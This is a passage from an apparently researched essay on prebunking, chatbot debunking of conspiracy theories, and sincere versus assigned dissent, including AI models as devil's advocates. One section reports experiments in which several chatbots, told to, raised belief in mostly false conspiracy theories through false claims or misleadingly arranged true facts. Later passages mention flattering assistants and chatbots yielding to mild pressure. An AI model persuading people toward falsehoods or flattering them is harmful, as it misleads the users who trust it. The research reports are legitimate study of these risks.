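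They found the same pattern when they combined 13 experiments. Discrimination improved by 0.17 standard deviations with the games and 0.09 without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Readiness to call items false rose by 0.57 with the games and 0.16 without them, a significant difference. The original Bad News study showed slightly better discrimination, but they attributed this to its true and false items not being equally ambiguous.

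This is good evidence that the games made people more suspicious, but weaker evidence that they did not improve people's judgement. The reported statistics are consistent with a true difference in discrimination anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4, so the games could still have produced a worthwhile improvement.

The inoculation researchers replied with a larger analysis, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026). They reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and concluded that both games and videos consistently improve people's ability to tell misinformation from real information. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis and quotes the team's claim that inoculation works "without inducing response bias", meaning without making people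 readier to call things false. A separate review of 42 studies, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, also gives evidence against the worry that inoculation causes general distrust. On average, inoculated people rated misinformation 0.36 standard deviations less credible and real information slightly more credible, by 0.20.

The critics still find no benefit in some settings. In Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's *Re-examining the bad news game* (2025), playing Bad News did not improve people's ability to tell true Indian headlines from false ones. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since van der Linden helped create the game and the videos and worked on the meta-analysis that supports them, while Higham worked on both of the critical papers. The meta-analysis should probably count for more, because it includes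 many more experiments and covers the videos as well as the games. But its average combines many kinds of test, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular game will improve people's judgement of a particular country's news.

*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. People believed fewer falsehoods but also became more sceptical of information in general, including accurate information. None of these interventions is a prebunking game, so the result doesn't settle the argument about Bad News, but it does show why researchers need to test true items as well as false ones.

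General suspicion could even help an echo chamber. Someone who becomes more inclined to doubt every news report may still trust a favourite radio host, because they don't think of the host as news. They would then trust outsiders less but still trust insiders as much as before.

### What separates a prebunk from preemption

Prebunking has the same form as the evidential preemption Begby describes, and the warning about political actors and climate change could almost be one of his examples.

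People who issue warnings nearly always think they are right, whether the warning is a prebunk or a preemptive smear. If Facebook had prebunked false claims about COVID-19 instead of deleting them, it would probably have warned users against the man-made virus theory too. To tell prebunks from smears, the audience needs differences that it can look for before it knows who is right, and three seem useful.

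It matters whether a prebunking warning is about techniques or people. Someone who learns how a false dichotomy works can look for it in any argument, and can still accept a sound argument from a speaker who has used one before. Someone who learns that a group of people lie has a reason to reject everything they say, which is fair only if their record supports the warning. But a warning about a technique can also become a way of dismissing people. The game Bad News presents conspiracy theories as a technique of misinformation, and someone who applied that lesson too broadly in 1972 might have dismissed the first reports about Watergate.

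Another is whether the speaker gives reasons the audience can check. Suppose postal votes take longer to count and usually favour one party. An official could warn voters before an election that the lead may change overnight, explain why, and point to counts from earlier elections. A candidate could instead warn that officials will call the count fair because they are in on the fraud. Both warnings predict what voters will hear later, but only the official gives them evidence they can check. The candidate's warning also makes any official denial seem to support it, as the ghost doctrine did for the cult leader.

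The last is whether the speaker applies the same test to their own side. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports an exploratory check in which an inoculation that stressed accuracy made people slightly better, by 0.11 standard deviations, at judging false statements that favour delaying climate action, but no better at judging false statements that support it. This is unsurprising, since the project was about disinformation against climate policy, but it suggests that people don't automatically apply a new skill to claims they or their teachers like. Designers could draw their examples of each technique from both sides, then test whether people flag them equally.

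The three tests help an audience decide whether a warning gives them a reason to discount something. They don't predict whether people will discount it. A smear could work very well despite failing all three, and a prebunk that passes them could still be ineffective.

### A chatbot that answers the believer's own reasons

People who design prebunks have to guess which claims an audience will encounter. A chatbot can instead ask people what they already believe and respond to the reasons they give.

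Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, give their evidence for it, and rate their belief from 0 to 100. Most of them then had a three-round conversation, averaging about eight minutes, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo tried to persuade them that the theory was wrong. The others talked to the same model about something unrelated. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

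In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group. It fell by about 21% in the debunking group and 1% in the control group. In a second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points, and belief in the debunking group fell by about 19%. When the team contacted people from the first experiment again after ten days and two months, their belief had not significantly recovered.

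These figures come from the accepted manuscript, and the team has since corrected its data. *Science* issued a warning, which Phelan summarises in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The screening criteria in the manuscript differed from those in the published code, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data covering 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, and they still report a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments. The main finding therefore looks secure, though the exact numbers may change slightly.

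This is hard to reconcile with the view that conspiracy believers are immune to counter-evidence. After the conversation, 27% of the debunking group in the first experiment rated their theory below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Even people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview became less confident, though only by about 6 points. But most of the debunking group still leaned towards their theory afterwards. The experiments suggest that some believers weigh evidence and adjust, roughly as a reasonable person would after eight minutes of good arguments against a view they had held for years.

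Participants might instead have been responding to politeness or to the novelty of talking to a machine. Several follow-ups make this less likely. *Just the facts* describes an experiment in which 1,297 people had one of eight versions of the conversation, and the effect survived most of the changes. According to a later paper by members of the same team, experiments of this kind identified facts and evidence as the key ingredient. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations also worked on people who thought they were talking to a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that the chatbot succeeded despite being seen as an AI, not because of it. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic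 Conspiracy Theories*, found that the method also worked on beliefs rooted in centuries of prejudice.

If a chatbot persuades people with facts, it should be less persuasive when few facts are available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on this, with 472 and 1,042 participants, run within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both, talking to the chatbot reduced belief in the conspiracy theories by about 7 points compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, and by about 6 compared with reading a list of known facts. These effects are around half the size of those found in 2024, which fits the idea that facts matter, although the samples and models also differed.

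When almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, the chatbot relied less on evidence than it had in conversations about older theories, and more on urging caution, asking questions and recommending credible sources. People became less sure that there was a conspiracy but no surer of the official explanation, which was sensible because there was hardly any official explanation.

The effect on beliefs about later events was mixed. Two months afterwards, when a gunman hid on Trump's property, participants from the debunking group had about half the odds of suspecting a hidden truth that the others had. People who had discussed Kirk's death scored about 3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, but they were no less likely to believe conspiracy theories about an attack on a church in Michigan a few weeks later. A chatbot may be better at correcting a particular belief than at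 teaching people to judge new conspiracy theories.

Participants in these experiments also talked to the chatbot alone, not in a forum whose members would reject anyone who changed their mind, as the Pizzagate believers rejected Welch. Probably few had heard that chatbots were part of the plot. In the 2024 study, Costello and colleagues found larger effects among people who trusted generative AI and institutions more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports a more direct test, in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics and persuaded them less when they had reason to think it was politically biased. A community that taught its members to distrust chatbots could therefore weaken the method.

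### The same skill used for false claims

People can respond to evidence without being able to tell whether it is real. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and told a chatbot to argue for or against it. A fact-checking model judged about nine in ten of the theories false. In the last of four experiments, participants talked to one of four newer models. The table shows how far belief moved on the 100-point scale.

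| Model | Rise when the chatbot argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

The chatbots were not consistently better at moving average belief toward the truth than away from it. When the researchers told the fourth new model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to argue for a theory, it usually argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points. This shows that a developer can build a model that resists such instructions, but the other three new models followed them in about nine conversations out of ten.

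False claims don't seem to have been necessary to raise belief. When the models argued for a theory, 89% of Gemini's checked claims were false, compared with 41% of Claude's, yet Claude raised belief by more. Even standard GPT-4o, instructed to be accurate, raised belief by nearly 5 points, in part by arranging true facts to suggest a false conclusion, much like the factual bot in Chandra and colleagues' simulation. Checking each claim separately would turn up few errors.

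There were some signs that people are harder to mislead than to correct. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. In the fourth, participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Debunking cut the share who would post in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points, while arguing for a theory raised it by less than 10 points with every model. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately suspect.

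False beliefs were also easy to undo. The researchers told misled participants that the chatbot had deceived them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, these participants ended up about 6 points less convinced than at the start. Outside an experiment, though, nobody would tell people straight afterwards that a chatbot had deceived them.

People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions. A chatbot that talks someone out of a false theory may rebuild some of the trust in outsiders that Nguyen hopes to restore. But if the person then trusts chatbots in general, they will be easier for the next one to mislead.

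## Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates, human and AI

The chatbots in Costello and Pelrine's experiments argued for or against a conspiracy theory because researchers told them to. From 1587 until 1983, the Catholic Church similarly appointed a "devil's advocate" to argue against each candidate for sainthood, for example by claiming that the candidate's miracles were frauds. Business schools have since taught managers to assign someone this role when a group is about to agree on a plan. Psychologists call this assigned dissent, as opposed to authentic dissent, in which people argue for views they hold.

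### The same arguments with and without an assignment

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted for years that faked dissent could be useful. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she describes an experiment she began at Berkeley in 1998. Four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and communicated only by computer. They discussed how much compensation an injured person should get for pain and suffering, and everyone initially chose less than $150,000 on a scale that went above $525,000.

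Each participant then saw that two of the others agreed with her. In one version, the third person agreed as well. In another, he sincerely wanted much higher compensation, and in another, he argued for it because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. The messages came from a script, so the sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made identical arguments.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who faced the sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts in favour of their original position, and Nemeth concludes that they seemed to be convincing themselves they had been right all along. But she compares them with people who faced a sincere dissenter, so the result is weaker evidence that a devil's advocate is worse than no dissent at all.

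Perhaps the devil's advocate failed because nobody knew what he really thought. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this with groups of four who discussed a management problem for eight rounds. An accomplice of the researchers typed the same dissenting comments in every group. She was a sincere dissenter in some groups and a devil's advocate in the others. The groups with a devil's advocate either didn't know her own view, knew she disagreed with what she was arguing, or knew she agreed with it.

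The participants then suggested as many solutions as they could. They came up with more solutions, and more creative ones, only after hearing the sincere dissenter. None of the three kinds of devil's advocate did better than the others, even though one of them openly believed what she was saying.

Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues studied real disagreement in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002). They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups, all three members privately favoured the same option, and in others, one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer, and real disagreement prevented this better than a devil's advocate did. The groups' level of confidence partly explained this.

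Real dissenters may know different things and argue harder than someone playing a part, so this experiment can't separate the effect of sincerity from that of better arguments. Nemeth's scripts avoid this problem, but her participants read messages on a screen and couldn't question the sender.

### What conviction tells a listener

Suppose you are 80% confident in a plan, and a colleague who judges plans correctly 70% of the time tells you it will fail. Her objection is 7/3 times as likely if the plan is bad as if it is good, so your confidence should fall to 63%. If your manager had told her to object, she would have done so whether the plan was good or bad, so her objecting would be no evidence either way, like the outsider's denial in the ghost example. Her arguments may still be good, though, and her role is no reason to ignore them.

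Assigned dissent can give you good reason to be more confident in a plan. If the devil's advocate searched hard for objections and found only weak ones, the plan probably has few serious faults. But the advocate may not have searched hard. *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, points out that devil's advocates have little to gain from pressing their case, and often don't. Their audience may then become more confident without good reason, because the weak objections work like McGuire's inoculations.

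This doesn't explain why Nemeth's openly sincere devil's advocate had so little effect, since everybody knew the advocate had reached the same conclusion as the sincere dissenter. People may judge how strongly someone holds a belief by how hard it is for them to express it. Disagreeing with three other people is uncomfortable, so someone who does it unprompted probably means it. Nemeth emphasises the courage this takes. She also suggests that people engage differently with a role-player, because there is no point in trying to change the mind of someone who is acting.

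Nemeth also argues that sincere dissent improves a group's thinking even when the dissenter is wrong. If so, part of its value is that it makes the group reconsider a question it had treated as settled, and the group may then find a problem the dissenter never mentioned.

John Stuart Mill similarly argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should hear opposing arguments from those who actually believe them. A fair summary by a teacher, or by a chatbot, would not be enough. Iordanou and Kuhn tested the idea in *Contemplating the Opposition* (2020) with 131 pupils aged 10 and 11, who debated whether their country should make electricity from gas or solar power. All the pupils had the same 24 information cards. Over eight sessions, some classes exchanged messages with pupils who held the opposite view, while others prepared their arguments with pupils on their own side.

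The pupils who had met opponents used more evidence in their final essays, and in more varied ways. They also did better in an essay on banning cigarette sales, a topic they hadn't discussed. This supports Mill's advice, but it doesn't show that sincerity caused the improvement. No class met opponents who were only pretending, and the pupils may have learned mostly from having someone reply to their arguments.

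### When an assigned dissenter helps

There is decent evidence that devil's advocates are useful when the alternative is no dissent. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk, which found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report that assigned dissent reduced groups' bias towards information that supported their views, though less than real disagreement did.

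*Uncovering hidden profiles* describes teams in which each member knew one fact that the team needed to find the best option. Such teams often choose badly because members talk about what they all know. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that discussed the problem freely, but had more personal friction. Assigning someone to disagree therefore doesn't necessarily spare a group the friction of real disagreement.

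These results are compatible with Nemeth's. Her experiments mainly give a reason to prefer a sincere dissenter when one is available, while these suggest what to do when everyone agrees. Inventing disagreement may even help a person working alone. Association for Psychological Science's *Imagining Dialogue Can Boost Critical Thinking* describes an experiment with 60 undergraduates in which writing a dialogue between imaginary opponents encouraged critical thinking.

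Real and assigned dissent may also work best together. In Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, groups of three repeatedly divided money between two alternatives, to test whether they would keep backing a losing choice. This tendency was weaker in groups whose members had disagreed from the start and that also had a devil's advocate. Having a devil's advocate may have made members feel free to keep pressing a disagreement they would otherwise have dropped, though the experiment did not test this.

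### Language models in the role

A language model seems well suited to playing devil's advocate because it can disagree with a group without losing friends. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research showing that people struggle to argue for things they don't believe and often raise superficial objections. A model can write fluent objections to almost anything.

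Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested this with 350 people in 120 small groups. The groups read profiles of real criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. They also saw a prediction from a second AI system, which the researchers had deliberately trained without data on Black defendants with few previous offences. This system predicted correctly for 37.5% of such defendants in the experiment and 62.5% of the others.

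The devil's advocate was OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In some groups it challenged the AI prediction, and in others the majority's first opinion. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or took part throughout. The version that took part throughout read each message and replied only if the writer was analysing the case and agreed with the position it was challenging.

Only the version that took part throughout and challenged the AI prediction made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a devil's advocate. This evidence is fragile, since the result was barely significant (p = 0.047) and Chiang and colleagues compared four designs. The improvement also came mainly from the kinds of defendant in the AI system's training data. The chatbot's criticism therefore seems to have done little to correct the system's worst errors, which were about the kinds of defendant its developers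 had left out of that data.

Challenging the majority had no significant effect on how well groups used the AI predictions. But only 17 groups had the version that both challenged the majority and took part throughout, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The most accurate groups gave the lowest ratings to their own performance and teamwork. People generally liked the interactive critics better than those that posted only at the start, so the critic itself was probably not what bothered them. A company that judged its meetings by how well people thought they went might abandon the version that helped.

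In a later experiment, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied groups in which disagreement is risky. They put 96 people into groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", and had each group choose a team leader and a contractor. The instructions gave seniors reasons to prefer the safe option and juniors reasons to prefer the ambitious one, and the seniors believed they would decide whether the junior got a bonus.

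A chatbot raised a counter-argument every eight messages, usually as a question. In a second version, the junior could also send the chatbot an objection privately, and the chatbot would reword it and post it as its own. Lee and colleagues expected this to protect juniors, because seniors couldn't tell which objections had come from a person.

| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No chatbot | Chatbot's own objections | Chatbot also passing on the junior's objections |
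|---|---|---|---|
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Feeling safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |

Juniors felt less alone in disagreeing when the chatbot raised its own objections, but when it passed on theirs, they watched the seniors ignore those objections. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." This was partly reasonable, because a chatbot that objects on a schedule will object whether or not anything is wrong. But the system hid where each objection came from, so a junior's sincere dissent looked like the chatbot's assigned dissent, and the seniors discounted it too.

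Only about a dozen juniors used each version, and their "sincere" views came from the experimenters' instructions, so the pattern matters more than the exact ratings. The chatbot didn't change whose view prevailed either, and about 80% of the groups' final decisions matched what the seniors wanted. In an earlier study by members of the same team, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior said that if the outcome was going to be the same, it was better to save energy and decide without AI.

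*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents* notes that earlier studies of AI devil's advocates focused on tasks whose answers researchers could check. Those studies are therefore a poor guide to disputes about values. Court records show whether a defendant reoffended, but no comparable record shows whether a society should imprison people for what they might do.

### Whether an assistant can disagree sincerely

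Chiang and colleagues suggested that a language model could offer "genuine opposing viewpoints", but they had told their model which position to argue against. By contrast, Product on Purpose's *Authentic Dissent*, a set of instructions for AI agents, says that any argument a model makes against a plan is constructed. It therefore tells AI systems to look for people who really disagree and help them speak.

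The second view fits a chatbot that someone has told to object, but it is harder to apply to one that objects unprompted. A listener can learn from an unprompted objection without settling the difficult question of whether a language model believes anything, provided the assistant would have stayed quiet if the plan had been better. People leave a building when a smoke alarm sounds, even though it has no convictions, because it rarely sounds without smoke.

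Suppose an assistant that nobody has told to disagree objects to 70% of bad plans and 20% of good ones. Its objection multiplies the odds that a plan is bad by 3.5. An assistant that flatters its users might object to only 30% of bad plans and 5% of good ones. Its rare objections would be stronger evidence, multiplying the odds by 6, but its approval would be only weak evidence that a plan is good. The objections of a devil's advocate that objects to every plan would leave the odds unchanged.

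Users can check for this by reversing the question, as with the second fowl. An assistant that drops its objection as soon as the user seems to like the plan is arguing whichever side the user wants. The seniors in Lee and colleagues' study said the chatbot's stance shifted with the group's opinion, so they took it less seriously.

Responding to a plan is only part of what makes human dissent valuable, though. An assistant takes no social risk by speaking, so its objection can't show the courage that Nemeth describes. If it gives way to mild pressure, as chatbots did in the test of false climate claims, its users can't easily have a normal argument with it either. On moral questions, an assistant's consistent objection may mainly reflect the values its developer trained into it. The user still faces a real disagreement, but it may be with the developer rather than the assistant.

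### Four ways to build dissent into an assistant

Outside evidence can fail because it never reaches people, they distrust its source, repeated agreement outweighs it, or they don't recognise it as evidence. Developers could address these failures with several kinds of dissent. Researchers have directly tested only the first kind below, and the entries for the others are inferences from related evidence.

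| Design | Failures it could repair | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned counter-argument | Evidence never arrives | People treat it as theatre, tire of it, or see a controversy where there is none |
| Quotations from real, named dissenters | Evidence never arrives; sometimes distrust and repeated agreement | False balance; exposure of the people quoted |
| Several models trained on different communities' values | Evidence never arrives; repeated agreement; sometimes unrecognised evidence | Caricature; too much to read |
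| Assistant reports its own disagreement | Repeated agreement, and some missing evidence | Spreads the developer's values |

An assigned counter-argument is easy to produce and helps people who wouldn't think to ask for another view. It does little about distrust, because anyone who discounts chatbots can discount its objections too. If an assistant objects to every plan and only one plan in ten is bad, nine out of ten objections will be to good plans, and people will learn to skip them all. *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (2026) found that some users resisted prompts designed to slow them down. The assistant should therefore raise objections when a decision is important or a group is agreeing suspiciously fast, and it should say that it is arguing a side on purpose. Without that label, an assigned objection to a vaccine could look like the assistant's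 real assessment.

Quoting real dissenters comes closest to Mill's demand. Readers can look up a dissenter's record and reasons, and can see that somebody formed the view without the assistant's help. They may also trust a dissenter from their own community more than any outsider. But the Pizzagate forum rejected Welch as soon as he disagreed, and an echo chamber will already have discredited most of the outsiders an assistant could quote.

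The Catholic Church tried something like this after it abolished the devil's advocate. It invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, a fierce critic of Mother Teresa, to argue against her canonisation. He objected, among other things, that she wanted to convert people to Catholicism. The Church listened and decided his argument was irrelevant. Hitchens was sincere, well informed and free to speak, but the Church was never likely to count wanting to convert people against a saint.

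An assistant that quotes dissenters must also say how common their view is. If 95 of 100 specialists accept a claim, quoting one from each side makes them look evenly divided. A junior employee or a member of a persecuted minority may not want to be named. But Lee and colleagues' relay shows that removing the name can destroy much of the dissent's effect, so the person who holds the view should decide whether to be named.

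Models that learned different communities' values might be better at explaining unfamiliar standards. A reader who approaches a moral question through individual rights could question a model trained on the writing of people who start from family duty, and keep asking until the objection makes sense. Törnberg and colleagues' partisan copies show that training can produce real differences between models, but copies trained on synthetic feedback might exaggerate or oversimplify what actual Republicans and Democrats think. Members of each community, including those who disagree with its majority, would need to check whether their model describes them fairly.

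People also need to see answers from more than one of these models. If each user picks the one that already agrees with them, the design will produce several echo chambers. Showing every user every answer would avoid this but soon exhaust them. An assistant could show one answer from outside the user's community and offer the rest, as long as the user doesn't always choose the same community.

An AI assistant that says when it disagrees can help someone whose friends all rely on the same source, provided the assistant doesn't rely on it too. It need not tire people, because it objects only when it disagrees. But if it raises the same moral objection with millions of people, it may pull public opinion towards its developer's values and so strengthen the feedback loop between AI and public values. It should therefore give its reasons and say what would change its answer, so that people can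 judge the objection without trusting the assistant.
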